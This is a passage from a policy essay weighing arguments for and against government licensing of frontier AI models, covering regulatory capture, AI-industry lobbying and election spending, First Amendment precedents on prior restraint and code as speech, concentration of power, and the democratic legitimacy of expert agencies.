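The hiring problem may be easier than the funding problem. Ball acknowledged that the British and American AI safety institutes had, by most accounts, recruited able experts. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, still expected government agencies to struggle. He did not want AI companies to write their own rules, but he thought regulators would need their technical input. The alternatives to licensing have the same weakness, because a court hearing a liability case or an agency running voluntary tests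 also depends on what the developer knows and is willing to share.

### Whether a government could enforce a licence

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, expected malicious developers to ignore a licensing law. Officials would have to monitor data centres for large training runs, and this would become harder as training became cheaper. In image recognition, the cost of training a system to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Kapoor and Narayanan thought licensing would bring a delay of a few years at most.

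The length of the delay depends on how fast costs fall. A 44-fold fall in seven years means costs halve about every 15 months. At that pace, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $10 million in about eight and a half years. Ball expected the cost of any given capability to fall tenfold in about a year, which would cut the wait to two years. Even two years would be useful if hospitals spent them repairing their networks, but the agency would have to keep moving on to newer models and stop policing older ones.

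Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that licensing would leave the market to a few companies, and that this concentration would be unsafe. When thousands of apps run on one model, a flaw in that model exposes them all. A job applicant could be rejected by every employer that uses the same hiring tool.

The objection that licensing protects incumbents conflicts with the objection that developers can easily evade it, because a licence that is easy to evade cannot do much to protect incumbents. Both can be true only if they apply to different people, with law-abiding startups giving up while criminals and some foreign developers carry on. That would be a poor result, but the claim that it would happen is narrower than either objection alone.

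### Evidence of capture in AI policy

If AI followed Stigler's model, the largest companies would be lobbying for strict licences. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of capture in 17 interviews with policy experts, held in January and February 2024. The experts worked in government, research and civil society, mostly in the United States. The researchers did not approach anyone then working at a company that developed general-purpose models. They defined capture to include rules that industry had weakened as well as those it had made too strict.

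In 15 of the interviews, experts said companies steer which problems policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned control of information. Most of the experts feared regulatory capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted it was happening. One said AI companies had not yet commercialised their products successfully enough to want regulatory protection. The other, an economist, thought the idea made no sense in an industry where a single training run can cost a billion dollars. Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy.

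This was a small sample, and outsiders can see little of what companies do in private. One of the two reasons for doubt also no longer holds, now that investors value Anthropic at nearly $1 trillion.

Spending on influence has grown since then. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to the watchdog POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta alone spent $5.9 million (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). These totals do not show what the companies lobbied for. Anthropic, which wants binding regulation, spent $3.53 million in the first half of the year, compared with OpenAI's $2.22 million (Digi.no, *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of *Financial Times* reporting).

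The election money is much larger and easier to interpret. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted over $180 million in gifts from AI developers, executives and investors before the 2026 midterms. The money went to super PACs, which can spend without limit on elections, and to groups that hide their donors. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reported that super PACs backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were trying to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers behind them.

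The two main AI super PAC networks were Leading the Future, which has large donors connected to OpenAI, and Public First, which favours regulation. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose one candidate for Congress, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York's legislature. Bores lost, but the industry did worse in November, when most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

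A campaign against regulation on this scale is evidence against the idea that AI companies mainly want licensing as a barrier to competitors. But companies that spend this much to prevent rules would presumably also spend money to soften them. A licensing agency might then give large developers lenient reviews while newcomers without lobbyists faced the full procedure.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) also found influence being used to push for weaker rules. It identified 249 instances of capture mechanisms in 100 news articles, and the claim that regulation stifles innovation was among the most common justifications. The study did not try to measure how much capture takes place. Its count also cannot show whether regulation does stifle innovation, since people may make that claim whether or not they stand to gain from weaker rules.

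### Safety advocacy as a capture strategy

Some opponents think warnings about AI are themselves a means of regulatory capture. According to an R Street Institute analysis, alarm pushes lawmakers towards controlling a technology they barely understand, which lets industry lobbyists and experts bend the rules in their own favour. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in 2023 that lobbying for licences "can be seen as regulatory capture". Altman had just asked the Senate for a licensing agency, and Brookings noted that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon said much the same.

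The charge that supporters of licensing want to protect incumbents is weaker in 2026 than it was in 2023. Altman has since asked for rules that do not slow OpenAI down, and people with a stake in the company are funding the campaign against state regulation. Academics with no frontier model to protect, such as Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus, have also called for approval before release.

A former congressional staffer gave Wei and colleagues a more plausible version of the capture argument: large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up. Anthropic, for instance, had a voluntary safety policy for years before it proposed that the law require safety frameworks. Wei and colleagues also cautioned that accusations of capture can serve the accuser's interests, and one of their examples was Andreessen Horowitz,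 which invests in AI startups.

### The risk of harsher rules later

Even if legislators reject licensing now, they could still impose it later. Birhane and colleagues noted that strict regulation has often followed a tragedy. Thalidomide, a drug that companies sold without adequate testing, caused thousands of birth defects and deaths and led to far-reaching reform of drug regulation. A legislature acting in the weeks after an AI disaster would probably write broader and less careful rules than it would today.

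Even someone who cared only about the speed of innovation should count this risk. If there is a one in ten chance of an accident that halts new releases for five years, the expected delay is six months, twice as long as the three-month review in the earlier example. The review would save time overall only if it cut the chance of the accident by more than half.

Opponents can answer that many predicted disasters never happen. Guha and colleagues recalled that when a company announced a synthetic life form in 2010, commentators feared that amateurs would build dangerous viruses at home. Congress held a hearing, but no such catastrophes followed. Guha and colleagues saw the same pattern in warnings about AI and bioweapons, and showed that Wikipedia contained pointers much like those students had got from chatbots in 2023. However, the comparison with 2010 no longer fits cybersecurity, given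 what Claude Mythos Preview found and what OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face.

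## The case that requiring permission threatens liberty

Some opponents would object to licensing AI even if the agency decided applications within a week, charged nothing and treated startups leniently, because they believe a free person should not need an official's permission to publish a program or use a powerful tool. They make two arguments. The first is that a model is a form of speech, so a licence to release one resembles a licence to print. The second is that if only approved organisations may have the most capable AI, those organisations gain power over everyone else. A ruling that models are not speech would defeat the first argument but not the second.

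### From licensed printers to film censors

For much of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, English printers needed a licenser's approval before they could publish a book. Parliament let the last of these laws lapse in 1695. The jurist William Blackstone later wrote that liberty of the press means freedom from restraint before publication, and that the law may still punish a writer afterwards. American lawyers call an official bar on expression before publication a prior restraint. Judges distrust it more than a penalty after publication, partly because the later penalty lets the public see the work.

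In the 1920s Minnesota let judges shut down a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. Officials used the law against the *Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis weekly that had accused them of protecting gangsters. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) the Supreme Court struck the law down 5–4. The majority allowed for exceptions, such as stopping a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troop ships in wartime. Supporters of AI licensing can argue that a similar exception should cover a model able to help build a biological weapon.

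The closest precedent for an approval agency comes from the cinema. Ronald Freedman showed a film called *Revenge at Daybreak* in his Baltimore theatre without submitting it to Maryland's Board of Censors. The state admitted that the board would have passed the film but prosecuted him anyway. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the justices threw out his conviction. They did not forbid states to review films in advance, but they required three safeguards:

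- The censor has to prove that the film falls outside the protection of the First Amendment, the free-speech clause of the US Constitution.
- Within a short period fixed in advance, the censor must either grant the licence or go to court. Any ban before the final ruling can only preserve the status quo, for the shortest fixed period that a sound court procedure allows.
- The procedure must guarantee a prompt final decision by a judge.

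The justices reasoned that a censor, whose "business is to censor", may care less about free expression than a court does. Maryland's highest court had overturned the board in all three reported cases. This does not show that the board was usually wrong, because three cases are few and exhibitors presumably appealed the refusals they expected to overturn. Justice William Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, wrote separately that he would have banned film censorship altogether, however quick the procedure.

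According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Freedman v. Maryland*, all but one of the states that still censored films stopped within two years of the new rules. Maryland rewrote its law to comply and kept censoring films until 1981.

### When code counts as speech

In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The US government classed strong encryption as a munition, and officials told him he needed a licence to publish the program's source code, the version that people write and read. He sued, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court ruled for him two to one.

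The majority found that cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas, and that the licensing rules failed the *Freedman* test. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, but the president had no deadline, and an applicant who lost could not go to court. The appeals court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules and the rehearing never took place. As a result, the most famous ruling that code is speech is not binding precedent. Another appeals court agreed in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. In 2001 a third upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did.

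A 2026 ruling is less favourable to Bernstein's position. Defense Distributed publishes files for making guns on a 3D printer, and New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to anyone who is not a licensed gun manufacturer (*Is Code Protected Speech?*, 2026). In February the Third Circuit upheld the restrictions in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), ruling that code for printing a gun is not automatically protected speech. The court refused in April to rehear the case (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers all communicative code, or only code with some further sign of expressiveness.

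### Weights and outputs

Nobody writes a model's weights the way a person wrote the encryption program Snuffle. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argued that this difference puts weights outside the encryption cases, because people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights mainly instruct a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, written about a 2024 California bill, added that nobody can read weights either. Leading experts needed months just to begin to unpack one medium-sized model. Another Lawfare essay disagreed and called language models "pure speech", because developers make them out of human expression.

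The dispute over outputs is about whose speech they are. Salib, a law professor, argues that they are nobody's, since developers build chatbots to say things that neither the maker nor the user has thought of or endorses. Barthold replies in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source. He also thinks a company exercises editorial control when it chooses training data and sets a model's guardrails. But Salib accepts that the First Amendment gives some protection to tools for speech, such as loudspeakers, though less than to speech itself. Even on his view, then, the First Amendment would limit how a legislature could license models.

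Whether a restriction survives in court depends heavily on the level of protection that applies. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that the restriction serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, and it usually loses. Under intermediate scrutiny, it needs only a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and it does not have to choose the least restrictive means.

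No Supreme Court decision settles which First Amendment test applies to AI models. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit over a teenager's suicide, declined to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output is speech, but let the company invoke its users' right to receive it. In January 2025 the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to American platforms. The Nation (2025) called the decision very good news for AI regulation, but Thorlin (2026) argued in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Dean Ball opposes a central regulator, but in Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* he doubted that the First Amendment would do much to stop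 burdensome AI rules.

A developer that wants a court to decide also has to sue promptly. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) criticised a September ruling against Elon Musk's side for treating a wait of almost three months as a reason to doubt that the loss of speech rights was irreparable.

Much would depend on whether the examiners refuse Marlow's model for what it can do, such as break into a hospital network, or for what it says, such as unwelcome answers about immigration. The *Lawfare* essay on the California bill compares the first kind of rule to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it also stops protesters from burning effigies. The essay agrees that a rule of the second kind, a ban on AI criticism of the government, would be unconstitutional.

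Biology is harder to classify. If Marlow's model wrote out the steps for making a pathogen, the danger would come from somebody reading and understanding them, which is how speech normally has its effect. The *Lawfare* article replies that courts have long allowed limits on very dangerous speech, including speech integral to a crime. That reply is strongest when the speaker is helping a particular criminal, and less certain when a company publishes a general-purpose model.

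Lighter rules do not avoid the problem completely. Courts used to be lenient towards laws that make businesses disclose facts, but recent decisions have made that leniency less certain, according to a 2026 analysis in Lawfare.

### *Freedman*'s safeguards at an AI agency

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, accepted that nobody knows whether weights are speech but argued that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway. Supporters of licensing have good reason to want these protections too, because without them a court could strike down the whole system years after companies and examiners had come to rely on it. But the film safeguards would change an AI agency a good deal, as they would if Congress applied them to Marlow.

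Applying *Freedman* would move the burden of proof from the company to the agency. Under Tutt's proposal or Russell's, Marlow has to show that its model is safe, but under *Freedman* the agency has to show that it is dangerous. Suppose the tests leave the examiners thinking there is a 30% chance that criminals could use the model to shut down hospitals. Marlow could not prove safety on that evidence, and the agency could not prove danger, so whoever carries the burden loses. Inconclusive tests are common in AI, so this rule might decide more cases than any technical standard. The justices put the burden on the government in a case about films, where a mistaken approval exposes an audience to an obscene picture, and that choice is much harder to defend when a mistaken approval could kill people.

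The deadline would be easier to adopt. Congress could give the agency 30 days to either clear the model or sue. In 1968 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected Chicago's film permits in part because the city's review took 50 to 57 days before a judge became involved. A three-month AI review would fail by that measure, though the justices said in *Freedman* that the right time limit depends on the industry. But a deadline cannot make testing faster. An agency that had not finished by day 30 would have to clear a model it did not understand or sue on thin evidence.

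The guarantee of a prompt ruling might be the hardest to meet. Chicago's courts had to hold a hearing within five days of the exhibitor's answer, but nothing obliged the judge to decide quickly, and the Supreme Court found that inadequate too. In *Freedman*, the justices cited as a good example a New York procedure for obscene books, which provided a hearing within a day and a ruling within two days after it. A judge can read a novel in an evening, but to rule on Marlow's model, the judge would need to follow disputed technical tests and perhaps classified intelligence. In the one Maryland case with a known timetable, the film's distributor waited six months for final vindication. A wait that long would take up half of the 12 months Marlow has to earn money from its model.

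The version of Anthropic's framework that sends the agency to court comes close to this design. Drug-style approval is much further away.

Congress might not have to adopt the *Freedman* safeguards. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a city can require permits for large gatherings in a park without those safeguards, because the officials are not judging what anyone will say. The city still needed clear standards and a way for applicants to challenge a denial in court. An AI agency would have a fair claim to the same treatment if it tested only whether systems could help with hacking or weapons, but not if it had a duty to make AI "responsible."

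### Power in approved hands

The argument from power appeared in May 2023, soon after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) wrote in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks of a technology have historically come from the people who control it. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, then used this claim to argue against licensing in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), his response to *Frontier AI Regulation*.

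Howard began by observing that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, such as a pen or a computer, will never do harm. A regulator that wants such a guarantee for AI models must therefore keep people from holding them directly and allow only a controlled service like ChatGPT. But those who have the model itself, including the staff of the company that runs the service, can do far more with it than the customers can. As AI becomes more powerful, this advantage becomes more valuable, and others have more reason to steal a model or train their own. Howard feared that only the very rich and the unscrupulous would have the most powerful technology, and that they could become stronger than any state. He thought this could undo the gains of the Enlightenment, which had spread knowledge and political power beyond a small elite. He preferred to regulate harmful uses and support open-source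 development, so that many people could help find and counter threats.

The argument has some force because it starts from the supporters' own premise that some models are dangerous enough to need a licence. Such models are also powerful enough to raise worries about the licence holders. But few people hold frontier models mainly because training is expensive and many companies keep their weights private. Even without a licensing law, Marlow's customers would get only the service Marlow decided to sell them. Licensing would instead threaten the main alternative, open-weight models, which Vagle describes as surging in popularity.

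A licence also does not always increase its holder's power. A licence to develop a model could limit what Marlow's executives do with it before release, and inspectors could enforce those limits. Howard would reply that this moves some of the power to the inspectors, who answer to a government with its own uses for AI.

His confidence in openness is justified only if defenders can keep up with attackers. If Marlow publishes its weights, the hospital's security staff can search for flaws with the same tool criminals use, but they have to fix every flaw because a criminal needs only one. Open-source software has often become safer because outsiders found its flaws and programmers fixed them, but programmers can't patch the human body against a new pathogen.

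### Leverage over what models say

A gatekeeper can influence speech without refusing anything. Suppose the examiners have found no fault with Marlow's model, but in late February an official rings the company and mentions that the model is rather harsh about the president's record. The official makes no threat. Marlow wants to release on 1 March, so it retrains the model to be kinder, and the licence arrives on time. The *Freedman* safeguards offer little protection, because there is no refusal for a judge to review. The fixed deadline helps somewhat, since it limits how long the official can delay the application.

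The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026) argued that policymakers have been quick to set limits for AI companies, while the government's power to punish those companies has few clear limits and endangers protected expression. This concern applied to the United States even without a licensing statute. Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) described the export controls of June 2026 as part of a licensing regime with opaque rules that officials were making up as they went along.

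Broadcasting shows how licensing can be used to put pressure on speech. In September 2025 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, objected to a monologue by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel and said the agency could act "the easy way or the hard way". ABC, whose stations need FCC licences, suspended the show within hours, although the FCC had not revoked any licence, and brought it back the following week. The government has also shown an interest in what AI models say, through an executive order of July 2025 that required federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. A buyer can reasonably specify what it wants, but the same condition in a release licence would apply to every customer. China attaches political conditions of that kind to its approvals of AI models.

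American law provides some protection. Officials may try to persuade a company to change what it carries, but they may not coerce it. Courts have drawn this distinction since a 1963 case about a Rhode Island commission that pressed distributors to drop certain books. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously let the National Rifle Association pursue a claim that New York's insurance regulator had pressured insurers to cut ties with it. In June 2026 Senators Ron Wyden and Ted Cruz introduced the JAWBONE Act to address what Techdirt described as the limited remedies for victims of such pressure. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* recounted that Anthropic won a preliminary injunction in March 2026 against the Defense Department, which had designated it a supply-chain risk.

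Anthropic could fight the designation because it was public and the company was rich. A small developer with one model awaiting approval has good reason to stay quiet. Cato's argument, like Ball's about lobbyists, is therefore strongest against agencies with wide discretion.

### A right to compute

Some opponents of licensing want a legal right that would block it. Montana was the first jurisdiction in the world to enact one, according to the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) protects the ability to "privately own or make use of computational resources for lawful purposes". It requires any restriction that infringes the fundamental rights to property and free expression to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, a test close to strict scrutiny.

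The act defines computational resources broadly, to include hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning. It limits government actions including tests and permits, so a Montana licence for AI models would have to meet its standard. But the act does not rule out every such licence. Its examples of compelling interests include addressing fraud, harmful deepfakes and the nuisances that data centres create. The list is open-ended, so a state lawyer could argue that preventing attacks on hospitals also qualifies. A court might also have to decide whether releasing a model without a required licence counts as a "lawful purpose".

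The act binds only state and local government and does not change federal law. Marlow could not use it against a federal agency, which is the kind of regulator most licensing proposals would put in charge. The act also requires anyone who lets certain AI systems control critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy, though they can write it after deployment. The bill's original title had called for "shutdown capabilities" instead.

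New Hampshire considered a similar bill in 2026. Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) records that it went to interim study and did not become law.

### The liberty of people who are harmed

A patient whose hospital cancels an operation after a cyberattack also loses some freedom, and had no say in Marlow's decision. Supporters of licensing add that governments already license explosives and control dangerous pathogens, and few people feel less free because of it. *The Once and Future Fable 5* grants that code is technically speech but points out that governments regulate many kinds of speech.

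John Stuart Mill considered a similar problem in *On Liberty* (1859): how to regulate the sale of poisons, which have innocent uses as well as criminal ones. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate, because that would make legitimate purchases expensive and sometimes impossible. He proposed instead that the seller record the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. Buyers would not need permission, but the record would help trace a poisoning to the person who bought the poison.

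Marlow could do much the same if it sold access to a model on its own computers. It could check customers' identities, keep records and cut off anyone who attacked a hospital, so someone who shares Mill's view has good reason to prefer those duties to a licence. Mill's compromise doesn't work for open weights, so the government has to either allow the release or stop it. Howard most wanted to protect open models, so the case for requiring a licence is strongest for the same models where the argument from power against it is also strongest.

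## The case that expert rule escapes democratic control

When a government decides whether to allow an AI release, somebody must decide how much danger the public should accept. Critics of expert rule say that examiners can estimate the danger but have no special right to make that decision. This objection applies even if the examiners are brilliant, honest and quick.

### Estimating a risk and accepting it

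Suppose Marlow's next model designs drugs. Two examiners agree that releasing it would save about 50 lives a year through better treatments, but would also add a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that somebody uses it to start an epidemic that kills 10,000 people. The expected loss is 10 lives a year, so the first examiner votes to approve. The second thinks an epidemic is worse than the same number of separate deaths, because it overwhelms hospitals and kills people who had no say in the matter. This examiner counts each epidemic death as ten ordinary ones, gets a weighted loss of 100 a year, and votes to refuse. The verdict depends on whether an examiner's weight is above or below five, and no test of the model can show which weight is right.

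Examiners must choose which harms to test for and what to assume when the evidence is thin, and those choices involve value judgments as well as technical ones. Their outlook may also differ from the public's. In Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*, 84% of AI experts but only 44% of the American public expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care. The experts may well be right, but an expert panel would probably start with a higher estimate of the lives saved than a panel of patients would.

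### Why knowledge does not confer authority

The American political scientist Robert Dahl (1985) made this argument about nuclear weapons in *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture he gave in Chile. He criticized guardianship, an idea dating back to Plato and Confucius that a specially trained and virtuous elite should rule. Guardians would need moral understanding, technical knowledge and the will to pursue the public good. Dahl thought nuclear specialists had no special claim to moral understanding. Their training did not equip them to judge whether a country may threaten to kill millions of civilians to prevent a war, and he suspected that it might even dull their moral sense.

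Dahl also doubted experts' technical judgement. American planners had put several warheads on each missile, although critics warned that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, and the Pentagon later suggested that both sides go back to single warheads. Dahl questioned relying on experts' good intentions too, citing Lord Acton's warning that power tends to corrupt.

One of Dahl's examples closely resembles the dispute over Marlow's drug model. One strategy has a substantial chance of preventing nuclear war indefinitely, but if it fails, nearly all Americans die. Another is much less likely to prevent war, but if it fails, about a quarter of them die. Dahl said there could be no expert answer to such a choice. He added that people often reverse their choice between two risky policies when somebody rewords the options, and that sophisticated respondents do this as often as naive ones. That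 evidence suggests experts have no advantage in choosing between risks, but it doesn't show that voters choose well. Shaveko objects in *The democracy and substantive justice* that some people inevitably have more of the virtues and skills needed to govern.

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), the philosopher David Estlund accepts that political questions have better and worse answers and that some people know those answers better than others. He denies that those people should therefore rule, and calls the inference the "expert/boss fallacy". In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he puts the objection as "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more than the patient, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and the hospital's patients never gave Marlow's examiners their consent.

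Estlund asks whether a justification for power would be acceptable from every reasonable point of view, not whether everyone actually consents to it. This test excludes the crazy and the vicious but includes many people who are mistaken. Reasonable people may suspect that experts share some trait that skews their judgement. In AI, that trait might be where they work. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, found that 60% of AI experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in private business. Whoever appoints a panel of experts can therefore influence its verdicts. According to *Authority and Expertise*, citizens who cannot judge a question themselves may find it just as hard to judge which expert to obey.

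Other philosophers think Estlund's objections rule out too much. Mulligan argues that they would also defeat democracy, since no system of government is acceptable to everyone Estlund counts as reasonable. Jason Brennan goes further and holds that rule by the well informed would be less unjust than universal suffrage, according to Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*. *Estlund on Epistocracy* gives a more modest reason for caution about expert rule, which is that experts who choose well from poor options may do worse than ordinary people who choose less well from better ones. For example, a licensing panel that can only approve or refuse Marlow's coding model cannot pay to repair the hospital's network, but a legislature can.

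### Delegation that voters can take back

Supporters of licensing reply that they are not proposing rule by experts, because Congress would create the agency by statute and could amend its powers or abolish it. Dahl himself distinguished delegating authority from guardianship, under which the people give up their authority permanently and can recover it only by revolution. He considered the abuse of delegated authority a serious but separate problem.

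Estlund also leaves room for delegation, saying in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that some bosses can be legitimate. His own model is the jury, whose verdict binds people even when it is wrong, because a trial tends to get the answer right and reasonable people can accept the procedure. An AI agency could similarly claim authority from the statute that created it and the quality of its procedures. So neither philosopher's argument rules out licensing. But much of the original objection still applies if Congress leaves the agency to decide how much risk is acceptable, or if voters cannot in practice change what the agency does.

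The political scientist Giandomenico Majone, who studied European regulation, argued in the 1990s that unelected agencies can be legitimate if an elected legislature defines their aims and powers and if they justify their decisions with reasons a court can review. He thought agencies should pursue aims that benefit nearly everyone, and elected politicians should make the decisions that take from one group to give to another.

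Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued in *Unelected Power* (2018) that a legislature should insulate an agency from politics only if it can state a clear goal for the agency, public preferences about that goal are fairly settled, and politicians would otherwise be tempted to abandon it. He also argued that the agency should not make major choices about society's values. His main example is central banks, where anyone can check whether inflation is near a 2% target.

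Under these principles, Congress would settle the dispute between Marlow's examiners in advance. It could tell the agency to refuse any model that raises the annual chance of an attack killing 1,000 people by more than 1 in 10,000. Marlow's drug model exceeds that limit tenfold, so the agency would refuse it. Congress could instead tell the agency to approve any model expected to prevent more deaths than it causes, in which case the agency would approve Marlow's. Either way, elected politicians would make the value judgement, and the examiners would only supply the estimate.

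The agency would publish that estimate and its evidence. Marlow, and ideally the hospital, could ask a court whether the agency had followed the statute. Every few years a congressional committee would compare the predictions with what had happened, and Congress could change the limit. If the statute merely said "unreasonable risk", the examiners would still disagree, and the result would depend on which of them had more allies on the panel.

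AI does not fit Tucker's test very well. Nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe the way statisticians measure inflation, and public preferences about a new technology are hardly settled. A narrow mandate, such as preventing biological attacks, comes closer because almost everyone shares that goal, but people will still disagree about how much medical progress to give up for it.

### From the voter to the examiner

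Democratic control over AI policy starts to weaken at elections. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) described a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI ranked last among 13 issues they cared about. The poll was for a group founded by Alex Bores, the candidate whom AI super PACs had fought over, so its sponsor had no obvious reason to play the issue down. People who rank AI last are unlikely to vote out a representative over it. The parties don't offer them an obvious choice either. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 39% of adults trust neither party to do a good job on AI.

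Congress may leave the hard choices to the agency, as Ball feared, and would then struggle to reverse a particular decision. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1983, one chamber cannot overrule an agency on its own, so Congress has to pass a law, which the president can veto. A 1996 act provides a fast track for cancelling agency rules, but it doesn't cover a decision about one company's licence. Congress still controls budgets and can hold hearings, but these powers are better suited to changing an agency's general direction than to correcting a single decision.

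Relying on outside evaluators can move the value judgement one step further from voters. Anthropic's framework would let the agency act when an evaluator finds a "significant" risk of catastrophe, so a private firm might be the first to decide what "significant" means. A voter who disagreed with the firm's definition would have to persuade a representative, who would have to persuade Congress to instruct the agency to make the firm change it.

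### What American law requires

Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give its lawmaking power to anyone else, but in practice this limit is loose. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has required only that Congress give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and 1935 was the only year in which it struck down laws for failing to guide the executive. In 2001 the justices unanimously upheld an instruction to set air-quality standards "requisite to protect the public health". In June 2025 they upheld another broad delegation, to the FCC, by six votes to three.

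A law that told an AI agency to refuse to license models posing an "unreasonable risk of catastrophe" would therefore probably survive a court challenge, so critics cannot rely on judges to make Congress decide what is reasonable. The Court is stricter when an agency claims broad new powers under an old statute. Since 2022 it has required clear authorisation from Congress for agency decisions of major economic and political importance, so an existing agency would struggle to set up a general licensing system on its own initiative.

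For 40 years, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended that practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. If Marlow argued that its model was not a "frontier model" under the law, a judge would now settle the question. Judges still defer to agencies on many findings of fact, such as whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, and Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion. The decision improves Marlow's chances on appeal but gives voters little more control, because they cannot remove federal judges.

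The president's power over agencies grew on 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The Court overruled a 1935 decision that had let Congress protect them from dismissal without cause. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions at will. On the same day the Court kept the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, because of the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition". A new AI commission would have no such tradition, so the president could probably remove its members at will if it wrote binding regulations or took companies to court.

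*Slaughter* weakens the complaint that voters cannot remove regulators, because voters elect the president, who can. But it makes it easier for a president to demand approval of an ally's model or refusal of a critic's, and it removes the insulation that Tucker's design depends on. MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) reported that 74% of voters want a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. *Slaughter* makes it harder to keep such an agency bipartisan, because even if Congress reserved seats for both parties, the president could probably dismiss members of the opposing party.

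The Congressional Research Service listed some tools that Congress still has, including Senate confirmation, supermajority votes and a minimum number of members for any decision. The effect of that minimum on AI would depend on the kind of licensing. If a five-member commission needs three members to act and the president dismisses three, the remaining two can neither approve a model nor block one. New releases would then stop if every model needs prior approval, but would continue unchecked by the commission if companies may release models unless it intervenes, as under Anthropic's framework.

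### The executives nobody elected

Without public review, Marlow's chief executive decides how much risk the hospital should bear. In November 2025 an interviewer on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* asked Dario Amodei who had elected him and Sam Altman. "No one," he answered, and gave this as a reason for regulation. Estlund's question is harder for an executive to answer than for an examiner, because no statute gives the executive the decision to put strangers at risk. The hospital's patients cannot vote the executive out or demand published reasons, and the investors who can remove the executive often profit from an early release.

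Opponents can answer that an executive decides for only one company, within laws that elected legislators passed, while an agency's refusal can bind the whole industry. Marlow's customers can also switch to a competitor, though the hospital cannot. The argument against executives supports public control, but expert licensing is only one form of it. A minister could make the final decision after hearing the examiners' estimate, or a legislature could make companies pay for the harm they cause.

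### What the public says it wants

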